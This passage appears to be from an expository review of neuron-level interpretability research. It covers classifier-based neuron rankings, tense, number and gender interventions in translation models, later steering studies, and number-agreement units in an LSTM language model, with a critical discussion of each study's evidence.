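In the companion paper, Dalvi and colleagues instead used labels to rank neurons. They trained a classifier to predict a word's part of speech, or another property, from all the encoder's neurons, then ranked the neurons by the sizes of the classifier's weights. In MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* (2019), Belinkov compared the neurons to knobs and said that "some knobs are more important than others". The researchers later included this ranking and the cross-model one in a toolkit called NeuroX.

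To get a short list of neurons without dropping those that carry similar information, Dalvi and colleagues combined the L1 and L2 penalties, a method called elastic net:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

- w is each of the classifier's weights.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of the L1 and L2 penalties.

They set both strengths to 0.00001, low enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. For each category, they then counted how many neurons, starting with those with the largest weights, were needed to reach 25% of the total weight.

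Months needed only a couple of neurons. Question adverbs such as "where" and the marks that end sentences needed fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a category is closed, with a small fixed set of words, or open to new ones. This makes sense, since there are only 12 months but thousands of nouns, which differ in many other ways. Even the month neuron was not perfectly selective, since the ten words that activated it most were nine months and "presidential".

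These counts depend on the classifier as well as the translation model, because a different penalty or a different share of the total weight would change them. They support the claim that months are concentrated in fewer neurons than nouns better than they support an exact count for either.

### What the lowest-ranked neurons contain

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking by keeping only the top or bottom 10% of neurons, about 200 in each case. In one version, they set all the other neurons to zero and used the classifier they had already trained. In the other, they trained a new classifier on the neurons they had kept. These are the results for English parts of speech in a translation model:

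| Neurons kept | Original classifier (% correct) | New classifier (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The bottom neurons had low weights because the original classifier had better sources of information, not because these neurons contained little. A new classifier trained on them was right 80.6% of the time. The original classifier was right only 15.8% of the time with only these neurons, slightly more than the 14.3% in another test, where a heavy penalty had shrunk a classifier's weights to almost nothing.

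If one classifier is right on 89.1% of words and the other on 80.6%, both must be right on at least 69.7%. The part of speech of those words can be predicted from either of two groups that share no neurons, which is stronger evidence of redundancy than the accuracy of either group alone.

It is less clear that all this information is about grammar. Giving each word its most common part of speech was right 91.6% of the time, which is better than either retrained classifier. A group of neurons that partly identified the word could therefore score well without representing its role in the sentence. Each group also had about 200 neurons, so many weak signals may have added up, as they did in the random sets of sentiment neurons. The result therefore doesn't mean that any single low-ranked neuron is a good detector of nouns or verbs.

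The gap between top and bottom was even smaller for German word forms, which include features such as case and gender. New classifiers scored 79.3% with the top tenth of neurons and 75.4% with the bottom tenth. The gap was usually larger in language models, averaging 25.5 points across all the properties tested, compared with 12.8 points in translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models may distribute information more widely, but they point out that their translation encoders read sentences in both directions and their language models in only one. The language models probably also had half as many neurons, so a tenth of them would be a smaller group.

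A later paper, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, gives a reason to be cautious about judging neuron rankings by classifier accuracy. It tested two kinds of classifier on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of them, one classifier given neurons in random or even reverse order could beat the other given its own top-ranked neurons. Accuracy therefore depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. The comparison between the top and bottom 10% of neurons avoids this problem because it used the same kind of classifier for both groups.

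The neurons that best predicted labels mattered less for translation than those at the top of the cross-model ranking. When Dalvi and colleagues erased neurons from the translation model in the order given by the part-of-speech classifier, BLEU fell less than when they erased them from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than when they started from the bottom. The two methods agreed on some neurons, particularly those for position.

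## Changing tense, number and gender by setting translation neurons, 2019

Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons that predict tense, number or gender influence the translation. They overwrote the values of these neurons while a model translated English into Spanish, then checked whether the property changed in the Spanish output.

They tried this because setting a gender neuron might make a translation system use the right gender when someone knew it from another source. In September 2018, Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", although the Turkish pronoun "o" can mean either "he" or "she".

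### The protocol

The test has five steps:

1. Tag the English sentences and their Spanish translations for the property, such as past or present tense. A program called spaCy does this automatically.
2. Align the words, so that each English word is linked to the Spanish word that translates it. The alignment program learned from two million United Nations sentences.
3. Find the neurons whose values on the English words best predict the property of the aligned Spanish words, using bell curves as for the parenthesis neurons.
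4. Run the encoder as usual, then overwrite the best neuron or neurons at the chosen English word and let the decoder translate.
5. Tag and align the new translation. The change succeeds if the chosen English word now aligns with a Spanish word that has the desired property.

The earlier search for tense neurons used the tenses of English verbs as labels. Here the labels come from the Spanish side because the aim is to change the output. The gender labels have to come from Spanish in any case, since English nouns have no gender.

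As in the erasure tests, the researchers overwrite the neuron after the encoder has run, and only at the chosen word. That word's other neurons and the states for the rest of the sentence stay the same. The decoder may therefore still get the original tense from elsewhere, for example from the state for a date or another verb.

### Choosing the new value

Bau and colleagues define the new value as follows:

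α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ - μ₂)

- α is the value that replaces the neuron's activation.
- μ₁ is the neuron's average on words with the property to change from.
- μ₂ is its average on words with the property to change to.
- β is a number that the researchers choose.

This definition is easy to misread, because a positive β moves the neuron away from the target. Suppose a neuron averages -0.3 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense verbs, and the aim is to change past to present. The middle column follows the printed definition, and the last column shows what happens if the two averages trade places:

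| β | New value as printed | New value with the averages swapped |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.9 | -0.9 |
| -1 | 0.3 | -0.3 |
| 0 | -0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | -0.9 | 0.9 |

In the printed formula, a β of -1 gives the present-tense average, and a β below -1 goes past it. The researchers may have meant μ₁ to be the target average, in which case a β of 0 would give the target and a positive β would overshoot it. The 2018 preprint and the published version have the same wording. The success rates don't depend on which definition is right, because either formula can produce any value. But anyone who repeats the experiment with the printed definition and a positive β will push the neuron's value in the wrong direction.

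### How often it worked

Tense was the easiest property to change. With the best value they found, and only one neuron overwritten, Bau and colleagues counted these outcomes:

| Change | Desired tense | Original tense | Both tenses | Neither tense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) | 1,225 |
| Present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) | 3,235 |

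The original tense rarely survived. In about four out of five failures, the English verb no longer aligned with any Spanish word in the past or present tense. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success because the change erased the tense. That is generous, since the decoder might have used an infinitive or a noun, dropped the verb, or produced something the alignment program could not match. The counts also don't include unmodified translations for comparison, so some of these verbs may have had no tensed counterpart even before the change.

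The difference between the two directions comes almost entirely from cases where the Spanish word did not have a single tense. When it did, the tense was the desired one 91% of the time for past to present and 86% for present to past. The neuron therefore strongly influenced which tense the decoder produced, as long as the decoder still produced a tensed verb.

Number and gender were harder to change than tense. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, both with five neurons overwritten. Overwriting more did not help. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model distributes these properties more widely than tense. This is possible, but if it were the whole explanation, changing more neurons might have worked better. Number may also be easier to recover from the unchanged words nearby.

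How well a neuron predicted a property was a poor guide to how well it controlled that property. In one English-Spanish model, the best neuron for finding plural nouns had an F1 of 0.85, while the best tense neuron had 0.59, yet tense was changed more successfully than number. The comparison is rough because the F1 scores are for English labels and for different tasks.

Overwriting neurons generally lowered BLEU, by about 2 points at the best success rate for tense. Some of this loss is unavoidable because BLEU compares sequences of up to four words with a reference translation, which has the original tense. In a 25-word sentence, changing one word in the middle breaks four of the 22 four-word sequences, even if the new sentence is perfect. We therefore can't tell from a 2-point drop how much the intervention damaged the rest of the translation. Human ratings of fluency and meaning would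 have been more informative.

### One sentence in Spanish and Chinese

Bau and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities". They say they picked their examples to show the method working.

The unmodified Spanish translation has "apoyó", the simple past. Setting the tense neuron to 0 at "supported" changed the verb to "apoya", the present. Setting it to -3 produced "apoyaba", the imperfect, which Spanish uses for ongoing or repeated past actions. The rest of the sentence stayed the same.

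They describe this as a transition from past to imperfect to present, but the imperfect does not lie between the other two on the neuron's scale. An LSTM's hidden state is always between -1 and 1, so the unmodified value must be well above -3. The imperfect appeared only at a value the neuron could never reach by itself. The change to the present is better evidence of what the neuron normally does, because 0 is within its range.

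The unmodified Chinese translation uses the plain verb "zhīchí" ("support"), which could refer to the past or the present. Setting the neuron to -50 made the model add "zhèngzài", which marks an action in progress, so the committee "is supporting" the efforts. This is a reasonable substitute for the English present tense, which has no direct equivalent in Chinese. Bau and colleagues think such a large value was necessary because Chinese doesn't usually mark tense. But -50 is 50 times the limit of the neuron's range, so the example is weak evidence about the neuron's ordinary role.

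The values for the other languages vary widely. Russian needed -1, French -20 and Arabic 10. In Arabic, changing the verb's neuron also changed a later phrase, from "the efforts of the authorities" to "the efforts that the authorities invest".

### Correct grammar with the wrong meaning

To change number, the researchers set a neuron to a range of values at the word "parties" in "The interested parties". This neuron is normally negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones.

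| Value | Spanish output | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | abiertas particulares | "open particular" (plural) |
| -0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | "interested observations" |
| -0.25, -0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | "the interested parties" |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | "the interested party" |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | "interested matter" |
| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | "great useful" (singular) |

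With the neuron set to 0.125, the article and adjective became singular along with the noun, although the researchers had changed the neuron only at "parties". Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which works like a language model and so tends to produce words that agree with each other.

Only 0.125 gives a correct singular translation in the table. At 0.25 the noun changes to a different one, and at 0.5 the phrase is nonsense. All of these values are within the neuron's possible range, so the neuron seems to affect the choice of word as well as its grammatical number.

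"Gran útil" could still count as a success, because the test checks only whether the aligned word is singular. The reported rates therefore measure how often the grammar changed. The share of translations that had the new grammar and were also good is probably lower.

### Why changing a noun's gender doesn't correct "he is a doctor"

Most Spanish nouns for things have only one gender. "Cuestión" ("question" or "matter"), for example, is always feminine, so the model has to choose a different noun to switch to the masculine.

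Without a large change to a gender neuron, the model translated "Questions relating to information" as "Cuestiones relativas a la información". With the neuron set to -1 at "Questions", it wrote "Temas relativos a la información", using a masculine noun with nearly the same meaning and changing the adjective to match. For "The interested parties", values of -0.25 and -0.5 changed "partes" to the masculine "partidos". Bau and colleagues call these nouns synonyms, but "partidos" usually means political parties, a narrower meaning than parties to a dispute or an agreement.

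The success rate for gender therefore depends on whether Spanish has a suitable noun of the other gender. Many nouns have no such counterpart, so the rate could be low even if one neuron controlled gender completely. This makes the 21% success rate weak evidence that gender is distributed over many neurons.

Correcting "he is a doctor" means keeping the profession and changing only the word that refers to the person's gender, from "he" to "she" in English or from "médico" to "médica" in Spanish. The gender of "temas", by contrast, has nothing to do with any person. United Nations documents probably contain many more nouns for things than for people, and the 21% figure doesn't separate the two, so we can't use it to estimate how often the neurons could change the gender of a doctor.

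A translator also needs to know which gender is correct, and no neuron can provide that information when the source sentence doesn't specify it. By the time the paper was published, Google Translate already offered both translations of the Turkish example.

Producing more feminine forms would not remove the stereotypes either. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) examined how models translate English professions into German and French. Models that translated one sentence at a time mostly chose masculine forms, even for stereotypically feminine professions. Models that also used context chose feminine forms much more often and were more accurate overall, but the gap in accuracy between professions that fitted a stereotype and those that went against it stayed the same or grew. Pushing a gender neuron towards feminine for every profession could have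 a similar result.

Belinkov told MIT News in 2019 that tracing gender neurons might help "remove or mitigate the bias" and described the experiments as "still a work in progress".

### Later attempts to control grammar

The tense experiment became a standard example of what researchers could do once they had found specific neurons. In the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), three of the original researchers, call the tense neuron a "switch neuron". They report that changing it successfully turned translations from present to past tense, although the experiment worked only 49% of the time in that direction. They also mention controlling gender and number, without giving the success rates.

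The closest successor to the experiment uses directions in a layer's activations instead of neurons. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied two transformers, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). They avoided single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so changing it can affect all of them. Instead they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. These come from a set with eight times as many features as the layer has neurons.

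They picked one feature each for tense, number and gender, and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then fed the translations back into the unmodified model and used a probe to see whether the property had changed. Each setting had 64 examples. Setting one feature often changed the property, though for some concepts it often failed to, and other grammatical properties rarely changed with it. The 2019 experiment did not report whether other properties changed.

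Brinkmann and colleagues still faced some of the old problems. They usually had to set the feature far outside its normal range and adjust the value for each concept and language, and the model sometimes produced nonsense, such as one word repeated endlessly. They also found that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

Their gender examples are closer to the doctor problem because they concern pronouns for people, as in "When Sarah was at the park, she". But the name already indicates the pronoun, so the intervention makes a correct translation wrong. This shows that the feature can control the pronoun, but not that it can correct a biased guess.

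Klerings et al. (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, had similar difficulties when they used directions to control tense and aspect (the difference between "she sleeps" and "she is sleeping", for example) in ordinary text generation. Steering could change the topic or degrade the text, and to avoid this they had to choose carefully how strongly, where and for how long to steer.

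Others have looked for grammar in parts of a network larger than single neurons. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in eight languages in Llama-3.1 8B. They found information about tense that carried over between languages, and traced it to the outputs of attention around layer 16. Attention moves information between words.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) did something similar for word order, by copying activations from one translation into another. In one example, Llama 3 8B was translating "the green car" into French, which puts the noun first, and the copied activations came from a translation of "the red chair" into Dutch, which puts the adjective first. Copying layer 14 made the model begin with the adjective, but still in French ("verte"). When layer 17 or a later one was copied, the adjective was in Dutch, and from layer 19 it meant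 "red" instead of "green". In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, copying one attention head, a small unit of the attention mechanism, changed the word order with little effect on the language. The effect on word order alone was generally modest, and it was negligible in a smaller model, mGPT.

Researchers still control multilingual models through individual neurons, but the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this work mainly as finding language-specific neurons and using them to choose the output language or improve performance in that language.

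*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) returned to neurons to control gender, but tested rewriting English sentences, not translation. It looked for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It then switched off the neurons found for two of these forms and asked each model to rewrite sentences in the third.

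On the larger of their two datasets, this raised the share of feminine words in feminine rewrites by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama. With 20-word sentences, that would be about one extra feminine word every 29 sentences for Qwen and every six for Llama. When the target was gender-neutral, the share of neutral words in Llama's rewrites fell slightly.

Human ratings showed a clearer benefit. Two people judged samples of 200 rewrites, and the share with the intended gender rose from 85% to 99% according to one and from 87% to 94% according to the other. One found that the rewrites kept their meaning slightly more often than before, while the other saw a fall from 93% to 86%. The instruction to the model already named the desired gender, so these neurons helped it follow a request. Bau and colleagues had set a harder task in 2019, when only the neuron's value indicated the desired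 change.

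## Number-agreement neurons in an LSTM language model, 2019

Bau and colleagues found that number was harder to change than tense in their translation experiments, and suggested that the models spread it over more neurons. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, published the same year, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues looked for number in a language model that predicts the next word. They found that matching a verb to a distant subject depended heavily on two of the model's 1,300 units. They also worked out how these units store number and which other unit seems to control them. Radford and colleagues had not explained the sentiment neuron in this much detail.

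### The agreement task

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Agreement is harder to predict when another noun comes between the two. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would choose "is". A noun such as "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject, is called an attractor. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) introduced a test in which a model reads a sentence up to the verb and then chooses between the verb's singular and plural forms.

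They first trained a small LSTM with 50 units directly on this choice, using about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences labelled by whether the verb was singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of test sentences, but most sentences are easy, and even a version given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. The gap was much larger on sentences with four attractors, where the full network was wrong 17.6% of the time and the error rate of the noun-only networks reached 84%.

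The full network relied heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor, it made errors in 3.2% of sentences without a relative clause and in 9.9% of those with one, such as "the landmarks that this article lists here are". The error rate rose to 25% for relative clauses without "that".

A network of the same size that learned only to predict the next word did much worse, making errors in 6.78% of all sentences and scoring below chance on the hardest ones. Even a large language model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of its two layers, chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of agreement.

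They also plotted the activity of units in the network trained on labels. In a pair of constructed sentences, unit 46 kept track of the main subject's number throughout, while unit 27 tracked the number of the most recent noun. They did not remove either unit, so the plots were only a hint of how a network might divide the task. Lakretz and colleagues later found a similar division in a language model.

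### Syntax or shortcuts

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) challenged the conclusion about next-word prediction. The researchers trained LSTMs with two layers of 650 units on about 80 million words of Wikipedia, without any labels. A model could get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove such clues, they replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model should still give "finds" a higher probability than "find".

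| Test | English, original (% correct) | English, nonsense (% correct) | Italian, original (% correct) | Italian, nonsense (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on counts of five-word sequences | 63.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| LSTM that sees five words at a time | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| LSTM with unlimited context | 81.0 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| Native speakers | not tested | not tested | 94.5 | 88.4 |

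The LSTMs came close to native speakers at agreement in Italian, and those that predicted text better also tended to be better at it. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that the networks learn abstract grammar from raw text. The English evidence is weaker. It comes from only 41 original sentences and their nonsense variants, and when a clause separated the subject from the verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% on the originals to 68.7% on the nonsense variants, so meaning had evidently helped.

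Other results suggested that LSTMs relied on shortcuts. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) compared errors made by people and by LSTMs trained on labelled verbs. The networks made far more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause ("the demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than in a prepositional phrase ("the demo tape from the popular rock singers"), while people made slightly fewer. The networks behaved as if relative clauses were always short, and their error rate more than doubled when the clause came right before the main verb. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) also reported that an LSTM language model did poorly on many controlled constructions.

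Scores on number-agreement tests don't show whether a network uses syntax, because a good shortcut can produce a high score and a network that makes a few errors might still have an imperfect grasp of syntax. Lakretz and colleagues therefore examined how one network produces its answers.

### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues used the English network that Gulordava and colleagues had released. Its units are numbered 1 to 1,300, with the second layer starting at 651. The researchers built sentences by filling fixed templates from short word lists, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs. For each template, they made 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted the network as right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

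They then fixed each unit at zero in turn and repeated the tests. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. In this table, a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Example | Intact (% correct) | Without 776 (% correct) | Without 988 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
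| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 test | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

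Removing unit 776 severely reduced agreement accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. In sentences with an attractor, removing the relevant unit usually brought accuracy close to chance. No other unit had a comparable effect.

The two units also matter in sentences without an attractor. Ablation lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points when three words ("openly and deliberately") separated the subject from the verb. It did not lower accuracy on short sentences, even those with one or two adverbs before the verb.

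This is stronger evidence than anyone had reported for the sentiment neuron, because the language model ran without the unit for the whole sentence. The templates were also important, because on the Wikipedia sentences removing unit 776 roughly quadrupled the error rate, but removing unit 988 had no large effect. A researcher who looked only at that average might have missed 988, the singular unit. Zhou and colleagues had made a similar argument about overall accuracy in image networks.

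### "The boy near the cars greets"

A unit that carries number from subject to verb has to store the subject's number, keep it while other words arrive, and influence the output when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues first described how the gates of a singular unit could do this, and then plotted the real ones. The singular unit stores "singular" as a negative value. In the ideal case, it would go through these steps:

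| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell value | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | -1 | The old value disappears and the unit stores "singular" |
| near | 1 | 0 | -1 | The value stays |
| the | 1 | 0 | -1 | The value stays |
| cars | 1 | 0 | -1 | The value stays, and the output gate opens |

The closed input gate at "cars" keeps that word from overwriting the stored number of "boy". The output gate opens at the same word because the network predicts "greets" right after reading "cars". The hidden state is then tanh(-1), or about -0.76.

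The unit's weights to the output layer are negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones, so this negative hidden state raises the score of "greets" and lowers that of "greet". If the weights were -1 and 1, for example, the unit would raise the score of "greets" by 1.52 relative to "greet", multiplying the odds of "greets" against "greet" by about 4.6.

If the sentence begins with "the boys", the singular unit's forget gate clears the cell but its input gate stays shut, so the cell holds roughly zero. The plural unit stores a negative value for "boys" and nothing for "boy", and it has negative weights to plural verbs. This helps to explain the ablation results. Fixing the singular unit at zero changes little after a plural subject, because the unit would have been near zero anyway, but after a singular subject it removes the stored number. Since the unit is often near zero in ordinary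 use, the damage is unlikely to come from an abnormal activation.

The real units follow this pattern, except that their input gates are still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the key rings are", the subject's number depends on "rings", so a gate that shut completely after "key" would keep the wrong number. When the subject is a single noun, as in "the boy near the cars", the word after it is rarely another noun, so the delay does little harm.

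The delay may also explain why the singular unit's cell value is below -1 just before the verb. The candidate g is always above -1, so a single write into an empty cell could not take the value that low. Either the partly open gate makes the value more negative at "near", or the forget gate does not fully clear the cell at "boy".

Each number unit also has positive weights onto the other's input and forget gates. Because the stored values are negative, these connections push the other unit's gates towards zero, so that it neither keeps an old value nor stores a new one. This makes it less likely that both units will be active at once.

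### Singular as the default

The intact network was more accurate on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" (92.0%) than on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" (87.2%). Lakretz and colleagues suggested that word frequency might explain the difference. The plural form of an English verb is also its infinitive, so it appears more often than the singular, and the network may default to it when the evidence for either form is weak.

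Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied the same network with the same sentences and found a more complicated picture. Their method splits each activation into a part that comes from chosen words and a part that comes from everything else, including the intercepts, which are constants the network adds to its weighted sums.

When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the contribution of the gates' intercepts, the network almost always chose the singular verb. It was right on 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" and on none like "the boys near the car greet". When they counted only the subject's contribution, it was right on every sentence of the second kind. They conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural one.

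Frequency does not explain this default, because the plural verbs in the test were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. The constants in the output layer do favour plural verbs, as frequency would predict. The network therefore has two opposing biases, and a single comparison of singular and plural accuracy can't separate them.

The ablation results fit well with the network defaulting to a singular verb. Without the plural unit, accuracy fell to 78.3% even on sentences like "the boys near the cars greet", where both nouns are plural. Without the singular unit, the network still did well on sentences like "the boy near the car greets". It seems to need the plural unit as evidence for a plural verb, and the singular unit mainly to counteract a plural attractor. Transformers may share this asymmetry, since Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found in *Encoding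 and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that changing plural features affected the verb more than changing singular ones.

### Ten units that follow the latest noun

Because deleting any single unit did not harm performance on the short sentences, Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units also encoded number. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the network's activity as it read the subject, then applied it without retraining at every other word. They used only sentences in which the second noun had the opposite number.

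They scored the classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if it always ranks singular and plural subjects correctly, 0.5 if it ranks them at random, and 0 if it always ranks them the wrong way round. When the classifier used only the cell value of unit 776 or unit 988, the score stayed high from the subject to the verb. When it used all the other units together, the score was fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to zero around the second noun.

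A score of zero means the classifier always gave the wrong number for "boy", whereas guessing would sometimes have been right. This happened because the other units still encoded number in the same form, but it was now the number of "cars".

The researchers identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Like units 776 and 988, they have output weights of opposite sign for singular and plural verbs, but their activity switches when a new noun arrives. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units. Lakretz and colleagues do not report the size of the drop, so it is unclear how much the network relies on these ten units for easy sentences.

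After "the boy near the cars", the short-range units favour "greet" while the singular unit favours "greets". Lakretz and colleagues observed that units 776 and 988 almost always held the right number even when the network predicted the wrong verb form. They suggest that interference from the short-range units may cause such errors, but did not measure it.

The decoding test could miss number information in the other units, because a classifier trained at the subject can read only the form that number takes at that moment, and those units might hold it in a different form later. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already found such a change in the same network. They trained a separate classifier at each position between subject and verb. Classifiers trained at the subject worked poorly at later words, while those trained at the words in between worked well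 at one another's positions. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network uses a short-lived code around the subject and a more stable one afterwards.

Their classifiers had access to every unit in a layer, so the stable code may largely consist of units 776 and 988. Training a new classifier at "cars" without those two units would show whether the subject's number is also encoded in other units. If it is, the network apparently makes little use of that information, since accuracy drops so much when the relevant number unit is removed.

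When Giulianelli and colleagues nudged the network towards the correct number right after the subject, accuracy on the original English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of only three sentences out of 41. On the 369 nonsense sentences, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a more convincing gain of about 18 sentences. The nudge did not strongly affect how well the network predicted a small sample of text.

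They also found that when the network chose the wrong verb, its activity often represented number poorly from the subject onwards. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the long-range units are almost always right and that errors come from interference. However, the two studies used different sentences. Subjects in the Wikipedia sentences may be rare or ambiguous, whereas the templates used a few common nouns such as "boy".

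### Unit 1150 and the "remember" signal

The gates of the singular unit have to respond differently to "boy" and "cars", although both are nouns. The gates also receive the previous hidden state of the whole layer, so other units could provide the information needed to distinguish the two words. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that tracked the structure of the sentence.

The researchers measured structure by syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth is 1 at "Ten", reaches 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Depth usually increases with position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words could seem to track depth. They therefore selected 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that depth and position were unrelated.

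A linear regression with an L2 penalty predicted depth from all the units with an R² of 0.85 on new data. The researchers picked out the few units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average and called them syntax units. Removing all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size. The difference was significant in four of the five tests and narrowly missed the usual threshold in the fifth.

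Only one of these units, unit 1150, was easy to interpret. Its activity rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped sharply afterwards. This happened when adverbs or a prepositional phrase came between the two, and also when a relative clause put another verb before the main one.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the two number units. This table shows how far its weights lie from the average incoming weight of each gate, in standard deviations:

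| Gate | Plural unit, 776 | Singular unit, 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | -16.2 | -7.2 |

Unit 1150 is positive between the subject and the verb, so its positive weights push the forget gates towards 1, which preserves the stored number. Its negative weights push the input gates towards 0, which keeps out the number of "cars". Lakretz and colleagues call this a "remember flag". At the end of the dependency, 1150 becomes negative and pushes the gates the other way, so the units can store the number of the next subject.

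The weights make this account plausible, but they don't show how much the number units depend on 1150. Lakretz and colleagues removed each unit in turn, so they must have removed 1150 as well, but only removing 776 or 988 consistently brought accuracy close to chance. If 1150 were the only thing protecting the stored number, removing it should have done similar damage, so other units probably help control the gates.

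A more direct test would set unit 1150 to a negative value just before "cars" in "the boy near the cars". If the account is right, the singular unit should lose the number of "boy" and the plural unit should store the number of "cars". Lakretz and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

### The subject or the first noun

In every ablation template, the subject is the first noun in the sentence. A network could therefore get the verb right every time by storing the number of the first noun until a verb is due. Critics had proposed this shortcut to explain the success of LSTMs. The ablations show where the network stores the number, but not whether it follows a rule about subjects or about first nouns.

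The activity of unit 1150 is better evidence of syntax. If the network simply held the first noun until any verb arrived, the unit would reset at the verb inside a relative clause, but 1150 stayed active past that verb. However, the researchers did not include agreement across relative clauses in their ablation tests, so the only evidence there is that the unit's activity follows the pattern expected of a unit that tracks syntax. Sentences such as "Near the cars the boy greets" would be a useful further test, because the first noun is not the subject. If the network uses syntax, the singular unit should store the number of "boy" and the plural unit should not keep the number of "cars".

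Lakretz and colleagues conclude that agreement in the network "cannot be entirely explained away by superficial heuristics". This is a fair reading of the evidence, but the network does use one such heuristic. Its ten short-range units track the grammatical number of the most recent noun, which is the shortcut that the agreement task was meant to expose. The network uses these units alongside a memory that seems sensitive to structure.

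This may or may not resemble human grammar. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, retrained the same kind of network on altered versions of English unlike any human language. In one, the words after a random point in each sentence came in reverse order. In another, a random word appeared 23 times in a row in the middle of the sentence. In a third, every word after a random point was replaced according to a fixed list.

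The network passed 79.3% of agreement tests after training on ordinary English, and 79.3%, 73.2% and 75.6% after training on the three altered versions. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only a few training runs, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The design apparently has no strong bias toward the structures found in human languages. A network trained on English may still have learned English structure, but its success is little evidence that it learned the way people do.

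Mitchell and Bowers also measured which of the ordinary network's weights mattered most for the choice of verb in each sentence. The important weights for two different sentences usually had little overlap. Changing the weights slightly to favour the correct singular verb in one sentence also tended to favour singular verbs in others, including those that needed a plural. They infer that the network has no unified concept of number agreement, which fits the network's use of separate units for long and short distances.

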